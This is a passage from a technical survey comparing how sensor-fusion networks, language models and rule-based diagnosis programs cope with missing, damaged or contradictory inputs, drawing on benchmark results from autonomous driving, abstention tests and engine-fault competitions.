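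Whether a network fails entirely without one of its sensors can depend on how the experimenter represents the missing data. *CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own network keeps 66.5 of its 70.0 points of mAP without cameras. It also reports that TransFusion, an earlier network, fails without lidar because it uses lidar to pick out candidate objects before it uses the images, and that SparseFusion fails if either sensor is missing. However, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gives SparseFusion a mAP of 55.4 with no working cameras. That experiment simulated the loss by replacing every image with zeros, so the network still had a number for every input value.

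### Damaged data from both sensors

A damaged sensor still sends data, and the network has to estimate how reliable the data are. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test with ten kinds of simulated damage at three levels of severity. Its measure, resistance ability, is the performance a network retains under damage, averaged over those levels.

Essl and colleagues tested their network on five of the ten kinds: fewer laser beams, fog, motion blur, misaligned sensors and badly timed data. They had trained it on missing sensors but describe no training on these kinds of damage. It retained 76.8 per cent of its NDS on average, compared with 74.9 for BEVFusion and 76.6 for UniBEV. Training on missing sensors therefore helped only a little with damaged data. The lead over UniBEV is especially doubtful, because dividing the average of the published scores on damaged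 data by the published clean score of 69.7 gives 76.3 per cent, slightly below UniBEV.

The same results show that choosing a network by performance retained can favour a version that scores lower on both clean and damaged data. Essl and colleagues chose a version of their network that averages the camera and lidar information. Another version, which uses attention to combine it, had a higher average score on damaged data (53.6 against 53.2). It retained a smaller share of its clean score, 75.4 per cent, only because that score was higher too.

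The timing test most closely resembles the stale readings described in the opening section. MultiCorrupt simulates bad timing by repeating an old frame with a probability of up to 0.6. At 0.6, the NDS of Essl and colleagues' network fell from 69.7 to 47, although each individual frame was undamaged. Essl and colleagues label their fog test "camera fog", but Beemelmanns and colleagues apply fog to both the images and the lidar points, so the drop in score doesn't measure how well lidar can compensate for bad camera images.

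Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five networks and traced some of the differences in performance to design. DeepInteraction, which did poorly, mixes camera and lidar data early and weights them equally, so damage to either spreads quickly. SparseFusion, which did well, largely processes the two separately until the final prediction. The best network, CMT, was trained with sensors missing at random. It also combines sensor data differently from the rest, so the test can't separate the effects of training and design.

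Working sensors can also conflict. If a camera shifts slightly on its mount, the images and the laser points place the same pedestrian in different spots. Narayanan and colleagues simulated a shift of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, which lowered the NDS of an early version of their network by 5.3 points. A learned correction for the shift reduced the loss to 3.2 points. Checking each sensor separately would have found no fault, because no reading was wrong by itself.

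### When a bad sensor is worse than none

Mohan found that a corrupted sensor can be worse than none. *UP-Fuse* (2026), which describes his own network in detail, reports a labelling score of 80.7 with cameras and lidar and 74.9 with lidar alone, so working cameras add about 6 points. If the systems that lost 5 to 16 points to corrupted sensors start from a similar score, a corrupted camera can easily lower the score by more than a working one raises it.

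In a more direct test, Dong and colleagues compared how six networks performed with severely darkened images and with blank ones, while the lidar worked perfectly. All figures are mean average precision (mAP).

| Network | Clean | Dark images | Blank images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoME | 72.1 | 44.6 | 63.8 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
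| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 58.8 | 53.7 |

The first four did worse with dark images than with none. The gap is largest for MoME, which has separate decoders for different combinations of sensors and a learned step that is supposed to choose the most reliable one. Its score falls by 8 points when the images are blank and by 27 when they are dark. Perhaps the selection step detects absent cameras better than dark ones, though Dong and colleagues don't test this. In these conditions, a rule that blanked the images whenever they were too dark would have raised MoME's score by 19 points. The same rule would have lowered DeepInteraction's score by 5, so a designer would need to test it on the particular network.

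Lidar may have the same problem. UniBEV scored 35.0 with cameras alone in Essl and colleagues' tests, but only 25.6 in Dong and colleagues' tests with cameras and a lidar missing most of its beams. The two teams used somewhat different set-ups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Dong and colleagues also propose a small module that corrects the combined camera and lidar information before the final detection step. It raised BEVFusion's mAP on dark images from 58.8 to 63.2, but the module had trained on the same eight kinds of simulated damage that the test used. A more independent test used 200 frames from a laboratory car, with no further training. The module raised BEVFusion's mAP on these frames from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 in real darkness. These gains are encouraging, although 200 frames is a small sample. The car also had only one camera, which may partly explain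 why its daytime scores were about half those on the standard data.

Another remedy is to choose a sensor separately for each object. In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) gave their network a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch, with a router that picks one of them for each candidate object. During training, they degraded one sensor at a time and taught the router to choose the other sensor's branch. The three branches performed poorly without the router, scoring 52.4 mAP compared with 70.7 for a single combined branch. Adding the router raised the score to 70.8, and adding an estimate of the overall driving conditions raised it to 71.1.

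Routing gains almost nothing on clean data, so its value has to come from bad conditions. Zhao and colleagues report that their network scored 69.2 in simulated fog without special tuning for it, 7.8 points above the best competitor, CMT, at 61.4. Dong and colleagues list CMT at 66.3 in fog on what appears to be the same test, which would cut the lead to about 3 points.

Choosing between sensors helps least when a single cause degrades both of them, as ice can do to two airspeed probes. Narayanan and colleagues found that simulated camera noise lowered their network's mAP by about a point at most, from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.6. Snow, which affects both cameras and lidar, lowered it to 65.2, below the 67.1 of an older network. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, the combined network FUTR3D scored 64.2 on clean data and the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 59.3, but in simulated snow FUTR3D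 fell behind, with 52.7 to CenterPoint's 55.9.

### Damaged weights and damaged inputs

Although networks can react this badly to a dark camera, they are believed to degrade gracefully. Much of that belief comes from connectionism, a 1980s movement that used networks of simple units to model the mind. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues pointed out that brain function tends to decline gradually as damage destroys more neurons, and that no single neuron is essential. Their networks behaved similarly because each piece of knowledge was spread over many connections.

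A neural network's tolerance of damage to its own connections doesn't necessarily extend to faulty sensor inputs. Imagine a network with three airspeed inputs, each connected to 1,000 units in the first layer. Cutting 30 of the 3,000 connections at random has small effects that partly cancel out. If sensor three wrongly sends a zero, its 1,000 connections carry that error to every unit in the layer at once. The remaining connections can't compensate unless training has prepared them to.

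Some connectionist networks could recall a stored item from an incomplete or partly wrong description, because the correct details outweighed the wrong ones. This requires many overlapping details, and three airspeed readings provide very few. A lidar scan provides many, and Narayanan and colleagues found that simulated thinning of the laser points lowered their network's mAP by only 0.3 points. When the lidar instead lost a large part of its field of view, the mAP fell from 74.9 to 46.0, because no remaining laser points covered the gap.

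A network whose average performance declines gradually can also make individual errors that are hard to spot. Hinton and Shallice, in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991), trained a network to connect 40 written words with their meanings and then damaged its connections. The damaged network sometimes failed to respond and sometimes gave the meaning of another word, which could be a related one. In a safety-critical system, a wrong answer like this would be a silent failure. Some kinds of damage to the weights also have severe effects. Flipping a single bit in a computer's memory can change a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, after which the network's output may be meaningless.

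The main counterexample to graceful degradation is the adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to the input designed to cause an error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would notice no difference. The network labelled the original "panda" with 58 per cent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99 per cent. They attribute such errors to small changes that add up because they all push the output in the same direction. If 10,000 equally weighted inputs each change by one unit in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and typically total about 100 units, but an attacker who chooses each direction can make them total 10,000. Having many inputs therefore helps protect a network against random noise but also lets an attacker produce a larger total change. For some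 networks, engineers can prove that no change below a given size will alter the answer, which good results on random damage cannot establish.

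## Language models with missing or contradictory premises

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It needs separate treatment because it can take in the same facts and rules as a symbolic reasoner, written as ordinary sentences, but keeps no explicit record of which sentence supports which conclusion. Its earlier answers become part of the text it reads, alongside the premises. If a premise turns out to be wrong, nothing marks the answers that depended on it. Some systems have the model translate the text for a logic solver, but in the tests below the model does all the reasoning itself.

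Most of these tests compare instruction-tuned models with reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models have learned to follow requests and usually answer fairly directly. Reasoning models have had further training and write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

### Three premises and a retraction

Suppose a program receives three premises about an airspeed sensor:

1. The heater on sensor three is working.
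2. If that heater is working, the sensor's reading is reliable.
3. If the reading is reliable, the autopilot may use it.

The program concludes that the autopilot may use the reading. A minute later, a message withdraws premise 1 because the heater report came from a different sensor.

A truth maintenance system labels premise 1 "out", meaning that it is no longer believed. "The reading is reliable" then loses its only justification, so the system labels it "out" too, along with the conclusion about the autopilot that depends on it. The denial of that conclusion has no support either, so the correct answer is now "unknown". A language model has to redo this reasoning from a text that still contains its earlier answer, "yes".

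Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, tested small language models on edits like this one. Each episode asks a question, changes one premise and asks the question again. Dhanda distinguishes three errors, which in the airspeed example would be:

- Inertia: the model still answers "true" after the message has withdrawn premise 1.
- Over-flip: the model changes its answer after an irrelevant message, for example that the cabin lights are on.
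- Blanket abstention: the model always answers "uncertain", which is right after the retraction but wrong before it.

| Model | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit | Inertia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% |

The inertia column covers only cases where the model was right at first and should have changed its answer. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every question after the edit, so its apparent improvement is not real. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added support for a conclusion and always wrong when it removed support. Phi-4-mini was right in two-thirds of the cases where the edit removed support.

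Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 episodes and took the most probable of three labels as its answer, so no model could reason in writing first. Larger models may do better. In *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how beliefs change after new sensory cues in a text, GPT-OSS-120B answered 83 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 61 per cent of the multiple-choice ones.

### Diagnoses that should change

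Doctors have to keep revising their conclusions as test results arrive. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compares a model's assessment of a patient from the evidence alone with its assessment when it also sees its own previous judgement. The comparison matters because a language model's earlier diagnosis is part of its input. The paper concludes that language models update their judgements unreliably and that a model's earlier judgement cannot replace the patient's evidence.

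*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests what happens when a medical guideline changes. In its main condition, the model receives the old recommendation, evidence from the new guideline, the year of each, and an explicit request to update the advice. Failures in this condition can't be due to the model never having seen the new guideline.

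Models that diagnose computer faults make a similar error. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) gives the example of a model that blames a database for discarding data. A later check shows that the database is working normally, but the final answer still blames it. The diagnosis programs described earlier would have recorded the check as a conflict and dropped that explanation, provided their model of the system covered the database.

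### Contradictory premises

Suppose nobody withdraws premise 1, but a new message states that sensor three's reading is not reliable. The premises then contradict each other. A language model may ignore the new message and follow the chain from premise 1 to the autopilot, whereas a truth maintenance system looks for a premise to withdraw.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen models on contradictory premises. Each prompt contained a starting fact, a chain of five if-then rules, some irrelevant rules, and a statement denying something that the chain implied. The models could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and only "indeterminate" counted as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models gave one correct answer between them in 840 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 per cent, with gpt-oss-20b among the best and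 Qwen3.5-9B at 42.5. Fourteen of the sixteen models scored at least 95 per cent on consistent chains of 128 rules, so chain length does not explain the low scores.

Accuracy also depended on where the contradictory statement appeared. One reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B, got 90 per cent right when the statement came last and 55 per cent when it came first. Some other models did better when it came first. De Kleer's labels don't depend on the order of the statements.

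The scoring is open to dispute, however. The prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic "true" is defensible because anything follows from a contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) instead treats every answer as "false" once the premises conflict, so conflicting premises about airspeed would also make "the landing gear is down" false. A designer therefore has to tell the model how to handle a contradiction before testing whether it does so. Islam and colleagues also tested no closed frontier models and no model with more than 27 billion parameters.

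### Missing premises

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of missing information. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others are unclear about what the user wants or leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

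Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often language models abstained when they should have. Their main comparison included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

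Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its answers to solvable problems, but it abstained as often as before or less often. The researchers suggest that the training reward is the cause. If a model is rewarded only for correct final answers, it gains nothing by declining to answer.

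This comparison is fairly convincing because each pair shares an underlying model, though there are only two pairs. The scoring is less precise because another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

Newer reasoning models of moderate size still have the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. All abstained less reliably than human volunteers, even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing. The models' instruction-tuned counterparts again did better.

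### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it never detects the missing information, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports many failures of the second kind in five reasoning models. On flawed mathematics problems, the share of correct abstentions ranged from 17 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54 per cent for Qwen3-14B, although the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. In some failures, the model made up the missing fact, such as a delivery charge of $9.99. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached its length limit.

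Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of space, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and by the end of the reasoning its accuracy was usually over 80 per cent. This shows that the information was present in the network, but it is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because a classifier can find information that the network doesn't use. In another check, Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, which told the models that it was.

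Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. They report that models with high scores on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of under-specified ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was at the bottom of that range, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on 21.1 per cent. Here "detection" means that the model's written reasoning mentions the missing information. Out of every 100 under-specified questions, the DeepSeek model:

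- missed the gap in about 55;
- mentioned the gap but answered anyway in about 27;
- abstained in about 19.

The second group has no counterpart in a correctly programmed truth maintenance system. A language model processes "the total is not given" as one more sentence in the text and can still write an answer after it.

### Remedies and their cost on solvable questions

Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. If a model judges the question unanswerable, it must stop and say so. The training rewards correct answers and justified abstentions, and penalises abstaining on solvable questions. They also tried instructing the original models to check for missing information first.

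| Model and method | Gap detected | Abstained | Solvable questions answered | Correct rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
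| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. But Qwen3 still missed 27 per cent of the gaps, and the instruction alone had already produced most of its improvement.

The loss on solvable questions, which Gu and colleagues call mild, is probably larger than it looks. The correct rate seems to count only the questions that the model answered, because one intermediate version had a correct rate of 89.0 per cent although it answered only 76.8 per cent of solvable questions. If so, the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from 92 to about 80 per cent of all solvable questions, and its wrong answers rose from 8 to about 12 per cent. The training would then reduce the total number of wrong answers only if more than about 5 per cent of questions lacked information. It could make silent failures more common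 in a system where gaps are rarer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for stopping soon after it has identified what is missing. Their reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions the gap. If a model mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. Across four models, this raised the abstention rate by roughly 15 to 18 points (the paper gives two figures) and lowered accuracy on solvable questions by 3. A plain penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9.

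Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It monitors the model's internal values as it reasons, and steers it towards abstaining when those values indicate that the question is unanswerable. On the same flawed mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 17 to 61 per cent. Across the five models, accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. The method appears to need fewer resources than retraining, but it works only if the engineer can read the network's internal values, and companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow this.

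### Oddities for which nobody wrote a rule

Language models also have an advantage over symbolic reasoners, which miss a contradiction if they lack the rule that would expose it. A language model is trained on a lot of text about aircraft and might flag two different airspeeds as contradictory without being given a rule. Gu and colleagues' original models detected about half of the gaps in their test without a rule written for each one. In one question, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model has to notice that the question doesn't give the total number of slices.

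General knowledge can also determine whether a conclusion should be withdrawn. *Belief Revision* (2024), by Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, presents a test of this. An aviation version might start with "if the pilot presses the button, the autopilot engages" and "the pilot presses the button". The third premise is either "if the airspeeds agree, the autopilot engages" or "if the co-pilot presses the button, the autopilot engages". Most readers would take the airspeed premise as an extra requirement and become less sure that the autopilot engages, but they would take the co-pilot premise as an alternative and keep the conclusion. Both premises have the same logical form, so a symbolic reasoner that took the sentences literally would keep the conclusion in both cases.

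The same flexibility makes it harder to rely on a model's answers. "Pitot tubes are heated" supports the default conclusion that a particular tube is heated, but "all pitot tubes are heated" makes that conclusion certain. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that high-end models have some ability to reason with defaults and contradictory information, but that models often confuse these two kinds of statement. On questions with "all", where the conclusion follows, scores ranged from 7 to 75 per cent.

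Some models are very good at spotting contradictions when the prompt mentions the possibility. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and asked them either to infer a position or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58, o1-mini in 91 and o4-mini in 99. But all 380 sets of statements were contradictory, so a program that always replied "inconsistent" would have scored 100 per cent. Before using o4-mini as an alarm, a designer would still have to measure how often it reports contradictions in consistent data.

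## Experiments that gave both kinds of system the same bad data

To compare a symbolic reasoner with a neural network, researchers have to give both the same task and the same damaged inputs, and count silent failures as well as correct answers. Scores for a median vote on airspeed readings and a network that detects objects around a car can't be compared directly, because the two systems do different jobs.

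The designers also need similar information beforehand. If the network trains on every fault in the test while the person writing the rules sees only a wiring diagram, the result mostly reflects the difference in preparation. The test should also include conditions that neither designer has seen, because both can tune their thresholds to the known faults. None of the experiments here meets all of these requirements, though a few come fairly close.

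### Competitions that counted the cost of a mistake

*First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) describes an early attempt at a common test. Twelve diagnosis programs competed, and those in the industrial track received recordings from an electrical power system in a NASA laboratory. The system had batteries, relays and loads like those of an aircraft or spacecraft. The organisers created faults by tripping circuit breakers, blocking commands and altering sensor data. The full system had 173 components, and some recordings contained three faults.

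By 2011 the organisers were scoring the decision that followed from a diagnosis. The power system stood in for that of an unmanned aircraft, and each program had to recommend continuing or aborting the mission. A needless abort cost 25 points for the lost mission. Missing a necessary abort cost 125, because the aircraft was lost too. Poll, de Kleer and colleagues (2011), in *Third International Diagnostic Competition*, report these results on 227 recordings:

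| Program | Detection accuracy | Needless aborts | Missed aborts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QED | 98.7% | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| AntigenDX | 98.7% | 4 | 2 | 350 |
| QED-PC | 95.6% | 5 | 2 | 375 |

QED and QED-PC compare measurements with the predictions of a model. AntigenDX classifies sensor faults with models inspired by the immune system, then uses written rules to find the faulty component. QED and AntigenDX detected faults equally accurately, but AntigenDX's mistakes carried seven times the penalty of QED's. A program that always recommended aborting would have received a penalty of 3,275, far more than any of the three. However, more than two-thirds of the recordings came from the previous year's competition, so the entrants could have practised on them.

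The same competition showed how a deadline affects symbolic diagnosis. Versions of the General Diagnostic Engine had 20 seconds of computing time to find faults in digital circuits. One chose its measurements by entropy, as de Kleer and Williams had proposed, and another picked a likely diagnosis and checked it. Lower scores were better. On a circuit with 160 components, the entropy version scored 12.4 and the simpler version 15.8. On one with 2,307 components, the entropy version did much worse, scoring 333.8 to the simpler version's 12.5, because it could not always generate enough candidate diagnoses in time.

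None of the eleven programs in 2011 was a neural network, so the competition had a good scoring method but couldn't compare the two kinds of system.

### Six ways to diagnose one engine

Neural networks took part in a later competition on a car engine. Jung, Frisk and Krysander (2024), in *The LiU-ICE Benchmark*, describe the task. A four-cylinder turbocharged engine runs on a test bench at Linköping University, and a program receives ten signals from it, 20 times a second. The program must detect a fault and then isolate it, which means naming the faulty part. There are four possibilities:

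- the pressure sensor at the intercooler, which cools the compressed air;
- the pressure sensor in the intake manifold, which feeds air to the cylinders;
- the airflow sensor;
- a leak in the intake manifold.

To simulate a sensor fault, the researchers multiply the reading by a constant such as 0.9 inside the engine's control unit. The control unit then acts on the wrong value, so the fault also changes how the engine runs.

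The entrants received 94 equations for the airflow but not their parameter values. They also received only eight recordings of about 30 minutes each, seven of them with a fault. In these recordings, the faulty manifold sensor always read low and the faulty airflow sensor always read high, but the test contained errors in both directions.

Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, compare the six entries from 2024:

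| Entry | Main method | False alarms | Faults detected | Named correctly once detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small neural networks and classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | Four adaptive equations and a rule table | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | Statistical matching to past data | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | Neuro-fuzzy models and an alarm rule | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | Deep network comparing groups of signals | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
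| 6 | Deep networks that compress the signals | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

No entry was a purely symbolic reasoner. The second, from the University of Bergamo, came closest to one. Its four short equations each predict one signal from others, and the program keeps refitting their coefficients to recent data. One equation, for example, predicts the intercooler pressure from the throttle position. If the pressure sensor starts to misread, the coefficients move out of their usual range. Explicit rules then name the fault, roughly as follows:

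1. If the first equation shifts, the intercooler sensor is faulty.
2. If the second shifts but the third does not, the manifold sensor is faulty.
3. If the third shifts but the fourth does not, the airflow sensor is faulty.
4. If the third and fourth both shift, there is a leak.

The fourth entry uses neuro-fuzzy models, which learn if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. It raises an alarm only after more than six abnormal samples, and only if they make up over 70 per cent of the samples since the first abnormal one. This filters out brief disturbances but delays the alarm, which came 4 to 39 seconds after the training faults began.

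Entry 2 named faults more reliably than entry 4, but it missed 16.9 per cent of them, while entry 4 missed 2.8 per cent. Jung and colleagues note that entry 4 either named a fault correctly or reported it as unknown. Its low score for naming therefore comes mostly from "unknown" answers, and it may well be the safer of the two. The averages for the six entries don't separate "unknown" from a wrong name, so an engineer can't calculate silent-failure rates from them.

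The false-alarm rates of 60 to 70 per cent for the deep networks may also overstate the problem in ordinary driving. They are averages over recordings, and in most recordings only the first two minutes are free of faults. All six entries did well on a complete fault-free drive.

### Larger faults and unfamiliar weather

If a network degrades gracefully, its answers should change gradually with the size of a fault. The sixth team, Merkelbach, Ahang and Najjaran, published results for each size separately. These are for the intercooler sensor:

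| Sensor error | In training data? | Detected | Named correctly once detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% low | No | 62% | 0.2% |
| 15% low | No | 95% | 95% |
| 10% low | Yes | 100% | 99.6% |
| 5% low | No | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5% high | No | 35% | 0.1% |
| 10% high | Yes | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 15% high | No | 100% | 0% |

The networks almost always identified an error of 10 per cent. When the sensor read 15 per cent high, they always detected a fault but never identified the right one, although a larger error should be easier to recognise. The team concluded that the system works on data similar to its training data, and recommended adding engineering knowledge.

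The weather may explain some of this. Air pressure and temperature varied between recordings, and each size of fault was recorded only once, so a network could learn to recognise the conditions on a particular day instead of the fault. Jung and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar conditions caused many of the false alarms. The fifth team removed the signals most affected by the surroundings but still had the most false alarms.

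How a team tested its own program also affected how well it could predict its final result. The fifth team split samples from the supplied recordings into training and test sets, and its network named 80 to 99.6 per cent of faults correctly. In the organisers' test, it named 37 per cent correctly. Neighbouring samples from one drive are very similar, so such an internal test can be too easy. The Bergamo team held out a whole recording each time, and correctly detected and named faults in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. Multiplying its detection and naming rates in the final test gives about 71 per cent, a much smaller drop.

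The equations were less useful than they had seemed. Jung, Frisk and Krysander had shown that the model's structure in principle allows a program to tell all four faults apart. Sztyber-Betley, who built the first entry, tried to use this result but found that tests relying on the same measurements had different theoretical sensitivities to faults. When she analysed the model with a second method, every test was sensitive to every fault. She then relied on neural network classifiers, whose results varied considerably when she retrained them from different starting values.

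The teams differed in skill, effort and choice of signals, and most made little use of the supplied model, so this competition doesn't show that rules beat networks. Still, both entries with almost no false alarms used explicit rules to interpret the output of their fitted models, rather than relying on a deep network alone.

### The hybrid that won in 2025

The engine returned in 2025 as part of a revived diagnosis competition. Pill, Jung and colleagues, in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, describe a final test on secret data, which could come from a different driving cycle. The score was

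((1 − false-alarm rate) + detection rate + isolation accuracy) / 3

where isolation accuracy is the average probability that the program gives to the true fault once it has detected one.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, describe the winning program. It works in three steps:

1. A transformer autoencoder, a network that compresses recent signals and tries to reconstruct the current ones, learns what fault-free driving looks like. A large reconstruction error suggests a fault.
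2. A written rule filters these suspicions. If 80 per cent of the samples in the last seven seconds look faulty, the program declares a fault and keeps the alarm on until the drive ends.
3. Four small networks each predict one signal from others, and a classifier uses their errors to name the fault.

The team chose the inputs for step 3 through structural analysis, which uses the variables in each equation but doesn't need the missing parameter values. The model has 94 equations and 90 unknowns, and the spare equations provide a second way to work out measured values. In theory, a leak should disturb only the third and fourth networks, and each sensor fault should disturb a different combination. The team first tried looking up these combinations in a table, but the results weren't consistent enough with noisy and limited data. A trained classifier did better, so it replaced the table, a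 symbolic rule that was correct in theory.

In step 2, a filtering rule improved the network's detection score, which is the average of its detection rate and its success at avoiding false alarms. The autoencoder alone scored 0.70 on the drives used for tuning. With the filter, it scored 0.93 on all the supplied drives with faults. The filter also delayed some alarms, and the program detected a 4-millimetre leak only in the last 14 per cent of the drive.

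| | Supplied drives | Secret city drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 0% | 52.6% |
| Faults detected | 87% | 100% |
| Probability given to the true fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

The perfect detection rate on the secret drives results partly from false alarms. The filter never withdraws an alarm, so a false alarm raised before the fault counts as a correct detection afterwards. On fault-free city driving, the false-alarm rate was 91.3 per cent. The autoencoder had learned one driving cycle and flagged another as a fault. The filter couldn't correct this because it treats any lasting anomaly as a fault, and the change in driving also lasted.

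The program won with 71.2 points out of 100, against 60.5 for second place. If its alarm had been on from the first second of every drive, with step 3 unchanged, it would have scored 55.4. Most of its points therefore didn't depend on distinguishing a healthy engine from a faulty one. The formula also rewards overconfidence. If a program assigns a probability of 0.6 to a fault in the airflow sensor and 0.4 to one in the manifold sensor, reporting those probabilities earns an average of 0.52 for isolation, while reporting 100 per cent for the airflow sensor earns an average of 0.6. In the competition, Coursey and colleagues converted their probabilities to 100 per cent for the leading fault because the scoring favoured it.

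The classifier, which used the engine's structure, handled city driving better than the autoencoder. For the three sensor faults, the probability it assigned to the true fault fell from 77.6 to 66.2 per cent. But the two parts had different tasks, and the classifier was trained on labelled faults while the autoencoder was trained only on healthy driving. To find out how much the structural knowledge helped, the team would have to test the same program without it. The secret drives also included no leaks, the fault the program was worst at identifying.

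### Wrong facts in a knowledge graph

An experiment on database reasoning compares a neural network more directly with written rules. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Ann, type, undergraduate student". An ontology defines the classes and how they relate, for example that every undergraduate student is a person. A rule-based reasoner combines the two to infer that Ann is a person. If somebody mistakenly enters Ann as a university course, the reasoner infers what follows from that instead.

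Makni and Hendler trained a network to do this kind of inference on noisy data and reported that it could reason effectively despite the noise. *Explainable Deep RDFS Reasoner* (Makni, Abdelaziz and Hendler, 2020) describes the task as translation, in which the network receives the facts about one resource, such as Ann, and produces the facts that should follow. The network can learn that something with an adviser and a degree is usually a person, and this pattern may outweigh one wrong entry. A rule-based reasoner treats that entry as true unless somebody has written a rule that would expose the error.

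This advantage covers a limited range of errors. The network's encoding uses a fixed list of the ontology's classes and properties, so it has no code for a new property. The ontology also determines the correct answers in training, so the network would learn any mistake in the ontology as if it were true. The rule language, RDF Schema, cannot express negation, so the graph can't contain both "Ann is a person" and "Ann is not a person". The experiment therefore tests false statements but not explicit contradictions.

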